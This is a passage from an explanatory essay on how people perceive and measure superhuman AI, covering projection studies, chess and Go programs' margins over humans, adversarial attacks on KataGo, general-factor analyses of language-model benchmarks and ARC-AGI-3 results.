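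People also expect an AI to choose as they would. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to make a series of economic decisions for themselves, such as how much risk to take with money or how generously to treat a stranger. The subjects then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if they came close to the average choice of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people had chosen than to what the AI chose. Individual predictions also followed the person's own choices, so cautious people expected the AI to be cautious.

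He and colleagues describe this with a short formula for the prediction a person will make:

ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (AI's choice − average human choice)

The number *r* measures how much people in general account for the differences between AI and humans. It is 1 if they account for them fully and 0 if they expect AI to act like an average person. The number ρ measures how strongly people project their own preferences onto AI. Suppose the average person would invest 40 dollars out of 100, the AI would invest 80, *r* is 0.25 and ρ is 0.3. Someone who would invest 60 dollars will predict that the AI invests 56, and someone who would invest 20 will predict 44. Their predictions differ because their own preferences differ, and both are far too low.

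Experience with AI didn't noticeably reduce this projection or make the predictions more accurate. People projected their own choices onto other people about as strongly as onto the AI, but they predicted other people much more accurately, presumably because other people are similar to them. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that people predict a mind by putting themselves in its place, and tests that claim on real machines.

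The experiment provides less evidence about ability, because choices about risk or generosity have no correct answers. It still suggests something about how people would imagine a superintelligence. If they predict what it would do by asking what they would do, they will miss any plan they couldn't have thought of themselves. This error makes the machine seem more like them, though not consistently weaker or stronger than it is.

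These findings come from studies of models that are now old. The most capable model Vafa and colleagues tested was GPT-4, and He and colleagues' subjects were predicting the behaviour of GPT-4o. He and colleagues expect that newer models may come closer to what people imagine, but think self-projection will persist because people with different preferences will still make different predictions about the same AI. It is less clear whether the ladder of difficulty will keep misleading people. If newer models seldom fail easy questions, people's guesses will become more accurate even if they guess in the same way. Vafa and colleagues also think people may change how they generalise as they get used to language models, so a survey from 2024 may not describe how people judge AI now.

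### Treating what we can't imagine as impossible

In *Improbable or Impossible?* (2007), the psychologists Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey asked 48 children aged four to eight and 16 adults whether extraordinary events could happen in real life. The children agreed with the adults that the impossible events couldn't happen, but they often said the same about events the adults considered merely improbable, such as finding an alligator under the bed. Preschoolers continued to do so in three further experiments that asked the question in different ways. Shtulman and Carey suggest that a young child tries to imagine how the event could come about, fails, and concludes that it couldn't happen.

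Adults know that an alligator could get under a bed, but they have more trouble with events that have no precedent. In *Cognitive Parallels Between Moral Judgment and Modal Judgment*, Shtulman and Tong (2013) asked 146 adults about 16 extraordinary possibilities, including whether humans will ever bring an extinct species back to life. Some people tended to look for reasons why a thing that doesn't happen can't happen, while others tended to look for ways it could. Phillips and Cushman (2017) found that adults often treat immoral or irrational acts as impossible until they stop to think, even though such acts are possible and sometimes common.

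Superintelligence has little precedent, so people's views on whether it can be built may depend on what they look for. Someone who looks for obstacles will soon find some, such as the cost of computing power or the mistakes that chatbots still make, while someone who looks for ways to build it will find those. Two people with the same information can therefore reach opposite opinions, each feeling that they have checked the evidence.

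Trying to imagine how a superintelligence would work is a particularly poor way to decide whether one could exist, because Vinge's limit means people will fail to imagine its methods whether or not it is possible. Many of the sceptics' arguments avoid this problem. For example, sceptics point out that chaos limits weather forecasts or that drug trials take years, and these reasons are sound regardless of what anyone can imagine.

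Imagining an outcome can also make people too confident in it. In an experiment published in 1978, the psychologist John Carroll asked people before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. They then thought the candidate they had imagined was more likely to win, although they had learned nothing new. A film or a detailed scenario about superintelligence could have the same effect, leading people to find one story too likely and hardly consider others.

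People can also believe that they have imagined something when they haven't. Dunning cites work by Rozenblit and Keil (2002), whose subjects said they knew how helicopters, flush toilets and cylinder locks work, but had to retract the claim when they tried to explain them. Every word in "far beyond the best human in every domain" is familiar, so people may think they understand the phrase because it is easy to read. Asking them to describe what such a system could do on an ordinary day would probably soon show that they don't.

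### From students and chatbots to superintelligence

The main doubt about applying this research to superintelligence is whether people would show the same habits of judgement when the gap in ability is huge. In the grading experiments, strong and weak students differed by a few answers on a test, and the only way to tell them apart was to read the answers. A very large lead might be much easier to see. People don't need medical training to notice that a disease has disappeared, and a company's rivals would notice if one machine kept winning all their customers. The grading experiments are probably a better guide to how people would judge a superintelligence's advice before acting on it than to how they would judge its results.

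The experiments also can't settle whether superintelligence is possible, because explaining why people find a claim hard to picture doesn't show that the claim is true. A person may reject the idea because they can't imagine it, and still be right. People who believe in superintelligence have the same habits of judgement as everyone else. They can be persuaded by a good story, or see a model solve one hard problem and assume that it can do everything easier.

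The three habits lead to different predictions, which researchers could test with existing machines. If people struggle to recognise skill greater than their own, specialists should notice that a machine has passed them in their own field before the public does, and laypeople should judge the machine's skill much better from its results than from its reasoning. If people judge machines by which tasks humans find hard, one foolish mistake should lower their opinion of a machine even after they have watched it do expert work in several fields. If the obstacle is imagination, a well-told story about a superintelligence should make people think one is more likely, even when the story contains no evidence.

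## How far and how fast machines passed people in games

The competing views differ over how wide the human range is and how much room lies above it. Both are easiest to measure in board games, because the rules stay fixed, players record their results and programs have been ahead of the champions for years. Chess doesn't fit either view well. On Yudkowsky's scale, a machine should cross the human range in almost no time and then keep improving. If the best people are already near the limit, a machine should stop improving soon after it passes them.

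### The lead in chess

Chess players measure strength with a system that the physicist Arpad Elo designed around 1960. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, and the difference between two ratings gives the expected score between two players. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. The weaker player's expected share of the points is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

D is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's. If D is zero, each player expects half the points. If D is 400, the weaker player expects 1/11 of the points, or about 9%. If D is 800, that share falls to 1/101, or about 1%, which means one win or two draws in a hundred games.

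Magnus Carlsen led the human rating list in December 2026 with 2804 points, according to the news agency Report's *FIDE reytinqi* (2026). The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates the free program Stockfish 18 at 3553 in its fastest games and 3665 in its slowest. By the Elo formula, Carlsen could expect between 0.7% and 1.3% of the points against Stockfish, about the same share as a good club player rated 2000 could expect against Carlsen. The reigning world champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, is even further behind the program, with 2710 points in November, according to Sportal.bg's *Синдаров с рекордна преднина в ранглистата пред световния шампион* (2026).

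These percentages are rough, because people and engines (chess programs) get their ratings in separate pools. A rating goes up when a player does better than the formula predicts and down when they do worse, so it only compares players who are linked by games. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, publishes lists for two kinds of chess with shuffled starting positions. Stockfish 18 has 4093 points on one and 3829 on the other, while another program, Dragon 3.3, has 3998 and 3734. Stockfish leads by 95 points on both lists, but both programs are rated 264 points higher on the first. Comparing 4093 with Carlsen's human rating would give him an expected score of one point in about 1,700 games, but that estimate is unreliable because the two ratings come from separate pools.

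When Stockfish's developers released version 11 in 2020, they estimated that it could play level with the human champion using a thousandth of his thinking time. If he had two hours for the game, the program would have about seven seconds. This was an estimate, not a match result. The Computer Chess Index rates version 18 between 225 and 395 points above version 11, depending on the speed of play, and the developers say that version 19 has gained up to 44 more.

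AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner's rating at about 800 points and the highest human rating, reached by Carlsen in 2014, at 2882. The human range is about 2,080 points, and Stockfish 18 is rated 670 to 780 points above Carlsen's record. Every 400 points multiply the stronger side's advantage by ten, so about five such steps separate a beginner from the best human, and programs have added nearly two more.

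Chess programs may be approaching a limit on their ratings. Between April 2022 and January 2026, Stockfish gained 92 points in the fastest games on the index but only 22 and 66 at the two slower speeds. Programs could still be getting better at chess, though. Two players who never make a losing mistake will draw every game, even if one understands the position far better, and Elo can't measure a difference that never affects a result. AI Impacts knows of no particular upper limit on chess performance.

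### Playing without a rook or a queen

Players can also measure a lead by giving odds, which means removing pieces from the stronger side until the game is even. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses odds to argue that intelligence isn't omnipotence. It puts AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 points. It estimates that without its queen, AlphaZero would play like someone rated 1500. A grandmaster (the highest title in chess) rated 2500 should then beat it easily. By Elo's formula, AlphaZero would score about one point in 317 games.

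Nobody had tried this with AlphaZero, but people have since played more than a million games against versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method, that start without one or more pieces. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) describes a contest with prize money in which the program played without a rook. Its opponents had ratings from 1900 to 2463 and 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move. The program moved at blitz speed (a few minutes per game) and played up to 12 people at once on a home computer. It won 18 games, drew eight and lost five.

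The program scored 22 points out of 31, or 71%. By the rating formula, a player who scores 71% is about 155 rating points stronger than the opposition, whose average rating was 2166. Without a rook, the program performed like a person rated 2321, a strong master. Most of the opponents were young and probably better than their ratings. Those who won had to play almost perfectly. When the website Lichess compared the humans' moves with an engine's, nobody had won with an accuracy below 97%, and some had lost with 90% to 92%.

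The program does even better in fast games. In blitz games that it started without a rook, it won 39, drew 11 and lost nine against grandmasters from the world's top 50. Larry Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's highest-rated players. Nakamura lost 14–2 when the program started without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook. He drew the match in which it started without its queen, played at bullet speed, which is faster than blitz.

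Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots on his own computers, then offered $300 to the first titled player who could win a 30-game series against a bot that gave up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games against masters. Kaufman then allowed people an extra second a move, and several more grandmasters tried and failed. Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, eventually won 20–14 over two or more days. People needed more than 70 moves on average to beat the bot, although they started from a position that any master would expect to win.

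The essay's estimate was wrong for fast chess but may be about right for slow chess. In blitz, a person needs to be close to international master strength (the title below grandmaster) to break even with the queenless bot. Kaufman found that rook-odds results differed by about 600 rating points between blitz and slow games. If the same applies to queen odds, the break-even rating in slow games would be about 1800, and a grandmaster rated 2500 would score more than 98% of the points. Kaufman estimates that in slow games an international master can break even with the program if it gives up a rook, and a strong grandmaster can if it gives up a knight.

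An ordinary chess program would do worse, because it chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best replies. Without a queen, it rates every move as losing and has little basis for choosing the one that will confuse a person. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) explains that the team retrained Leela on games against an engine that imitates strong human play. The retrained version started 18 games without a knight against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, winning 14, drawing two and losing two. The best earlier program, Komodo Dragon, had won three, drawn eight and lost ten against grandmasters at the same odds. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler says that in odds games, creating and keeping tension matters much more than playing the best moves, and that the program often has to accept an even worse position to do this. Its success therefore comes partly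 from exploiting human mistakes, which is a different skill from playing perfect chess.

Strong players also misjudged the margin. In *How I Managed to Finally Beat LeelaKnightOdds With Black*, a member of a Dutch chess club recalls that his teammates, most of them rated 2200 or higher, laughed when they heard about the bot that plays without its queen. They lost the first three games. Players at that level know that programs beat world champions, but their sense of what a queen is worth came from playing people, and it was a poor guide against this program.

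### Go before and after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. The game has far more possible positions than chess, and programs were weak at it for much longer. According to Slate Star Codex, the best Go program in 1997 won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. By September 2015, no program had beaten a professional without a head start.

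A month later AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. Professionals who studied those games found mistakes in the program's play and mostly thought it was well below the level of Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. Lee expected to win his March 2016 match against AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1, but he lost 4–1.

The professionals had reason to be confident, because Fan was much weaker than Lee. But AlphaGo's games against Fan were five months old, and the professionals underestimated how much the program could improve in that time. They also had trouble recognising its better moves. Move 37 of the second game looked so odd to professional commentators that one took it for a mistake, and players now count it among the most famous moves in the history of Go. The commentator's reaction resembles that of Dunning's students, who marked a better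 answer wrong because it differed from their own, though one move is only an anecdote.

AlphaGo also changed what professionals thought about perfect play. A weaker Go player can start with extra stones on the board, and professionals used to ask how many the best human would need against a god who never made a mistake. Two or three was a common guess. Early in 2017, after a new version of AlphaGo had won 60 online games in a row against top players, the world number one, Ke Jie, wrote that people had spent thousands of years on the game and that perhaps none of them had touched the edge of its truth. That May, he lost all three games of a match against AlphaGo. In January 2018, he lost to Fine Art, a program made by the Chinese company Tencent, despite starting with two extra stones. Nobody thinks Fine Art plays perfectly, so a perfect player could probably give him more than two stones.

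Grace (2020) notes in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that by October 2017 a newer version of AlphaGo was winning 89 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten Ke Jie five months earlier. A score of 89% corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points, so AlphaGo still had room to improve by that much after it had beaten the best human.

Programs showed that strong human players had been largely right about chess but partly wrong about Go. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* points out that AlphaZero found no secret way to win at chess. It rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and experts can explain most of its moves. It mainly does what good players do, more consistently. In Go, professionals had to give up some of their old rules. For example, they used to consider it a beginner's error to invade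 an opponent's corner early in the game, but now they do it routinely because programs do.

### How long the crossing took

AI Impacts, Grace's research group, has estimated how long programs took to get from a beginner's level to that of the best or best-trained humans. The table shows its estimates for chess, Go and labelling photographs, the last from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). It also includes Rick Korzekwa's (2020) estimates for StarCraft, a computer game in which players build and command armies in real time.

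| Task | Beginner or untrained level | Top or trained level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 |
| Labelling photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Draughts programs also took more than 30 years to go from amateur level to the world title. Arthur Samuel's program played like a decent amateur by 1962, and Chinook, from the University of Alberta, became world champion in 1994. Draughts left little room to surpass the best human, however. Marion Tinsley, the best human player, lost only a handful of games in four decades, and in 2007 Chinook's developers proved that perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw.

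Several of these dates are uncertain. The starting date for chess comes from a 1999 diagram with no cited source, and another diagram shows a stronger program in about 1950. The end date is 2006 because a program's rating first passed the highest human rating that year. If we used Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov instead, the crossing would have taken 40 years. In StarCraft, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a player who had finished about 13th in that year's world championship circuit, which shows only that it played at a high professional level. How well it compares with people also depends on how fast the rules allow it to give commands.

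Even so, decades is much longer than the day or month that Yudkowsky's diagram suggests. This evidence led Scott Alexander to consider the possibility that the range of human ability is very wide. He compares it to size among animals, where most of the variation is among whales.

The results with photographs give some support to his other suggestion, that brains are badly suited to chess. The first complete chess program played at about a beginner's level, and programs then took half a century to reach the top. With photographs, researchers needed more than 14 years to match an untrained person but only three more to pass a trained one. People inherit excellent vision, so even an untrained person is hard to match and practice adds relatively little. They inherit no comparable talent for chess, so beginners are terrible and practice adds a great deal. If this is right, Yudkowsky's narrow human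 range may be realistic for tasks that our brains evolved to do, but wrong for tasks that people invented recently.

But the evidence from photographs is weak. AI Impacts informally recruited the five untrained people, who scored between 74% and 89%. The trained human was one researcher who had learned many of the categories and got 5.1% wrong. Nobody practises labelling photographs from childhood or competes at it for money, so we don't know how well someone would do after training for it as Carlsen has for chess. Alexander's example of self-driving cars also counts against the explanation.

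A commenter on Slate Star Codex suggests that the crossing took so long because early chess programs searched through sequences of moves, and the number of sequences multiplies with every extra move. If each extra move means ten times as many positions, and computers double in speed every two years, then after 20 years computers are about a thousand times faster, but the program can look only three moves further ahead. Its progress would be slow and steady at every level, including levels that no human has reached. In that case, the 49 years reflect the search method and the speed of computers as much as the distance between a beginner and a champion.

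Another commenter suggests that machines so often seem to end up within the human range, which puzzled Alexander, because people hold contests only where both sides have a chance. Nobody organises a match between a person and a computer at adding columns of figures, so such tasks never appear in a list of crossing times. Leaving them out would make slow crossings look more typical than they are.

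The number of years also depends on whether researchers already have a method that works. People spent decades looking for methods and building faster computers, but once DeepMind had a method that worked, AlphaZero needed less than a day of training. So Grace's figures are a reasonable guide for tasks where current methods fail, and AlphaZero's training time is a better guide for tasks where they succeed. Both sides can be right about chess and still disagree about which case a new field will resemble.

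### Tricks that beat superhuman Go programs

A program can be far better than every professional and still lose to an amateur who knows its weakness. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program played an enormous number of games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned from what worked. It eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

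The attacker forms a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, then gradually surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from the outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. A decent human player would see the danger in time. The attacker is so bad at ordinary Go that amateurs beat it easily. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo in early 2023 without help from a computer during play.

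KataGo's developers then trained it on such positions. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested three defenses for a Go program, including this training, and found that a newly trained attacker could beat each one. Lee Sedol's only win against AlphaGo may have been an early sign of the same problem. AlphaGo had assigned a very low probability to his 78th move in the fourth game, and it played badly soon afterwards.

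These defeats show that even in a single game, "far beyond the best human" depends on the opponent. KataGo is far ahead of the opponents it normally meets, on average, but not of someone who has studied its weakness. No Elo rating shows this, because Elo ratings rest on the assumption that a player who beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would see it as another case of strange intelligence. The Leela bots exploit human weaknesses in a similar way when they give up sound moves to reach positions in which masters make mistakes.

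But the researchers had advantages that an opponent outside the laboratory might not have. They could play the same copy of KataGo as often as they liked, and it never learned from its losses. A program that changed after every defeat would be harder to trick, and a person can rarely practise against a rival in secret.

### From games to open-ended fields

Chess, Go and StarCraft show that the best people can be far from the limit of what is possible, even at what they have studied longest. Generations of professionals spent their lives on Go and were still several stones short of perfect play. A surgeon or a diplomat could be just as far from the limit without knowing it. But in some games, such as draughts, the best people have very little room to improve, and nobody has found a way to tell from inside a field how much room is left.

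One response to the Effective Altruism Forum essay is that machines' advantage over people grows with the complexity of the game. In noughts and crosses, any adult can match a perfect machine. In chess, machines win mostly by doing what people do, only better, and in Go they also overturned some of what people believed about the game. If this pattern continues, the advantage should be larger still in business or war, which allow far more options than any board game. The essay expects a more modest advantage. It argues that a superintelligence asked to design a fusion power plant would start from approaches people already know, run imperfect simulations and then need experiments, because it would work under the same physical laws as human engineers.

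Complexity gives a better player more opportunities to use their skill, but three or four games are too few to establish a trend, and the games differ in more than complexity. Every game on the list has fixed rules and a definite result, and most work has neither. Mathematics is closer to a game than most fields are, because a computer can check a formal proof, and AI has made rapid progress in it.

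The odds games model a real contest better than an even match does, because a new machine would start without money, factories or legal rights. They suggest that a large advantage in skill can make up for a surprisingly large disadvantage in resources, but that people do much better when they have time to think and can simplify the position. However, the rules of chess guarantee people their extra pieces and their time on the clock, while in a real contest the more skilled side could try to take away either.

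The bots also needed many training games. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a developer says the team used to generate 100,000 for a set of odds and now generates 400,000 or more. A computer can play that many games of chess in a short time and know the result of each, but nobody can run a company or negotiate a treaty 400,000 times.

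## Do machine abilities rise together?

Stockfish is rated hundreds of Elo points above the world chess champion but cannot play noughts and crosses. A superintelligence would have to surpass the best human in practically every domain, and how likely that is depends partly on whether abilities rise together. Suppose a future system has a 95% chance of surpassing the best human in each of twenty domains. If the results are independent, it has about a 36% chance of doing so in all twenty (0.95²⁰). If a single underlying ability decides every result, so that the system surpasses the best human in all twenty domains or in none, the chance is 95%.

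Psychologists found *g* by looking at which test scores correlate across people. Researchers now apply the same methods to language models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test.

### Extracting a common factor

The method starts with a table of scores. Here is an invented one with four models and three benchmarks.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Reading images |
|---|---|---|---|
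| A | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 60 |

We first subtract each column's average, which is 50 in all three, and divide by the column's spread, so that every benchmark counts equally. We then calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. It is 0.8 between maths and coding, 0.8 between maths and reading images, and 0.6 between coding and reading images.

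The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models, given that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Here the weights are 0.61 for maths and 0.56 for each of the other two columns. The component has a variance of 2.47. Each adjusted column has a variance of 1, so the total is 3 and the component accounts for 82% of the variation. The models' general scores on it are −1.82, −1.28, 1.28 and 1.82. Another component, the difference between coding and reading images, accounts for a further 13%. It separates C, which is better with images, from D, which is better at code. Factor analysis, a related method, is designed to leave out variation peculiar to one test, so its percentages differ somewhat.

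A strong common factor shows that models which are better at one thing tend to be better at others, but not that any of them is better than people. This is because the calculation starts by removing the average score for each ability. If every model had scored 20 points lower at reading images, the component would have the same weights and would still account for 82%, even if all four models were now worse at it than a child.

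Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a similar idea for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. It places each model's capability, *C*, and each benchmark's difficulty, *D*, on the same scale. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

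The number *a* sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If *a* is 0.1, a model ten points above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model thirty points above it should score 95%. The formula resembles Elo's, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. It lets Epoch AI compare models released so far apart that any single benchmark would be too hard for the early ones or too easy for the late ones.

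The index doesn't measure how many times more capable one model is than another. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100.

### How much one factor explains

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models on 12 tests of reading, knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. In people, the average correlation is usually 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance.

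Models may therefore have a stronger general factor than people do, though some of the difference comes from the tests. Many tests had hundreds of questions, and models don't get tired or distracted, so chance affected the results less. On the tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was lower, at 0.63. None of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, and Ilić and Gignac accept that such a narrow selection may have inflated the factor.

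Other researchers have found the same pattern with different tests. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports that one component accounted for 75% of the variance across eight Danish-language tasks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzes a July 2026 leaderboard of 96 model configurations and 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the share is only about half, probably in part because the benchmarks are more varied and include understanding videos and operating a computer.

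Zhu also tested how well the single number predicts scores. He left out one work benchmark at a time and predicted each model's score on it from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the differences between models, and three factors explained 81%. That small advantage disappeared with another family of statistical methods. So a buyer who knows a model's average score already knows most of what these benchmarks can show about how it compares with other models.

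Not every study finds one dominant factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three, for reasoning, comprehension and predicting text. *DEPART* (2026), which compared models in many languages, found that a model that did well on one test of language understanding tended to do well on others, but this pattern did not hold for reasoning tests. A model's result on a particular reasoning test typically differed by about 12 percentage points from what its general level would suggest, while models typically differed from the overall average by about 6 points.

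### Release dates, size and training

Scores on different benchmarks could be correlated because a model from 2026 does better than one from 2020 at almost everything. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates will tend to show higher correlations. Similarly, among children aged four to fourteen, those with bigger feet know more words, because feet and vocabulary both grow with age. Among ten-year-olds alone, the link would nearly vanish.

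Researchers can check this by predicting each score from a model's release date or size and analysing only what is left over. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, corrected for size in this way, measuring it by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The average correlation between his tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, and Zhu corrected for release date. The table gives the share of variance that the leading component or factor explained before and after each correction. The percentages for Kearns are the size of his largest component divided by the number of tests.

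| Study | Models | Tests | Corrected for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | size | 62% | 49% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | release date | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | release date | 74.5% | 59.6% |

Size and date explain part of the common factor, but a large part remains. It is uncertain how much to correct for them. In Zhu's data, the fall is 14.9 points, with a margin of error from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33.

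The remaining correlation could have several causes. Two models released in the same month may differ in how much their developers spent on them, and a richer developer can improve mathematics, coding and writing separately. Most developers also train on much the same text from the internet and know which benchmarks their customers will look at. Psychologists similarly disagree about *g*. Some think it reflects a real property of the brain, such as processing speed, while others think test scores are correlated because the tests draw on large, overlapping sets of skills.

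Epoch AI's analyst describes two possible reasons why AI models improve at many tasks at once, called "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a contingent world, each ability needs separate work, and models improve across the board because developers fund all of it. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

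The analyst sees a little evidence for the contingent world in his second component, which he calls "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it. Models with high scores are relatively good at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively weak at advanced mathematics and understanding images. Anthropic concentrated on coding and similar work, and this did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. But the component was only borderline significant, and the models in the analysis are now old.

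Krakauer goes further and argues that the general factor is breaking up as developers specialise. On four tests, it accounted for 92% of the variance among models released in the year to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024. The later group contains just four models, so even random scores would give the largest component at least a third of the variance. When Krakauer instead adds models one by one in order of release, the factor's share of the variance stays above 90%.

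### Expert mathematics and simple games

AI models' abilities can rise together even when the same models fail elementary tests. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a general factor across 156 models and then gave ten recent ones simple tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can't contain one. Eleven people averaged 0.96 out of 1 on the easy picture version. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs, and its scores varied widely between runs. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.63 on a picture version, and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information. The human samples were tiny and the models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how large the gap is now.

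A newer case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation designed to test how well a system learns something unfamiliar. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games. Scores depend on how few actions a system needs compared with human players, so a score of 60% doesn't mean it solved 60% of the games.

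OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) credits the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in the mathematics of networks. The same model scored 7.8% on the benchmark's puzzle games. OpenAI attributed much of the low score to the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, and the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that explanation, but the experiment supports it. The higher score is also closer to ordinary human play than it sounds, since OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would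 have scored 48%.

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, did far better in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, where the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The best score was 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's method of managing the model's memory. The table shows how much the score depended on the harness and on how much reasoning the testers allowed.

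| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's memory management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort with OpenAI's memory management, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of the levels. The human players remembered their thoughts between moves, so this comparison seems fairer than one in which the model loses its own. The standard harness still exposes a weakness. Astra could not reliably write itself good enough notes for a puzzle game, though OpenAI reports that it scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Astra also did worse with a little reasoning than with none, which would be odd in a person.

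Even the near-perfect score is for a narrow kind of task. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and does not claim that Astra has reached AGI.

### Whether the gaps will close

The ARC-AGI-3 results favour the view that gaps close as systems improve. On the standard harness, the best OpenAI score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between two models released months apart. The foundation had wrongly expected people to keep their advantage in learning from few actions. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to think more gaps could close. It suggests that some lasting weaknesses exist because too little training effort has gone into them, not because the ability is out of reach.

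The same paper argues that making models larger won't necessarily even out their abilities, since training may keep favouring some over others. A small experiment suggests how a system that does well overall could still develop new gaps. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes networks that learned a task with two steps. The first adds up numbers from a board of records, and the second uses one of the totals to set the chances of what comes next. The researchers trained the networks only on the second step. The networks still learned the first, but with gaps that explained some of their failures on the second. If large models learn in a similar way, developers could fix the errors they notice and still leave gaps in the underlying skills. Whether these models do learn this way is unknown, because researchers rarely know which steps a task requires in a large model.

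New benchmarks don't usually give clear evidence for either view. Developers work hard on well-known benchmarks, so a rising score may reflect attention to that one weakness. But researchers prefer to publicise tests that leading models fail, as Epoch AI notes, so new failures would keep being reported even if they were becoming rarer.

A better test would choose the tasks before anyone knew how models would do on them. Researchers could draw two hundred tasks at random from ordinary and professional life, keep them secret, and compare each year's best system with the best people. If the gaps in machine ability close, the number of tasks on which people lead should fall towards zero, even when it includes tasks that no developer trained for. If new gaps keep appearing, the systems' average score should rise while the number of tasks on which people lead levels off, though those tasks may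 differ from year to year.

Epoch AI's analyst suggests testing for the deep world by finding an unusual benchmark that models haven't seen in training and checking whether scores on it follow general capability. This is hard for outsiders, who don't know what models have seen. A developer could also train a model only on mathematics and measure whether it became better at, say, negotiating.

A contingent world could still produce a superintelligence. If separate work raised the chance of surpassing people from 95% to 99% in each of the twenty independent domains, the chance of surpassing them in all twenty would rise from 36% to 82%. But developers would have to work on each domain separately, and progress would be slowest where they can't get good training data. In a deep world, progress in mathematics and coding would also help in the domains that lack good data. The common factor in today's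 scores is therefore some reason to expect broad improvement, but much weaker evidence that machines will come to beat people on every item.

### Choosing which example counts

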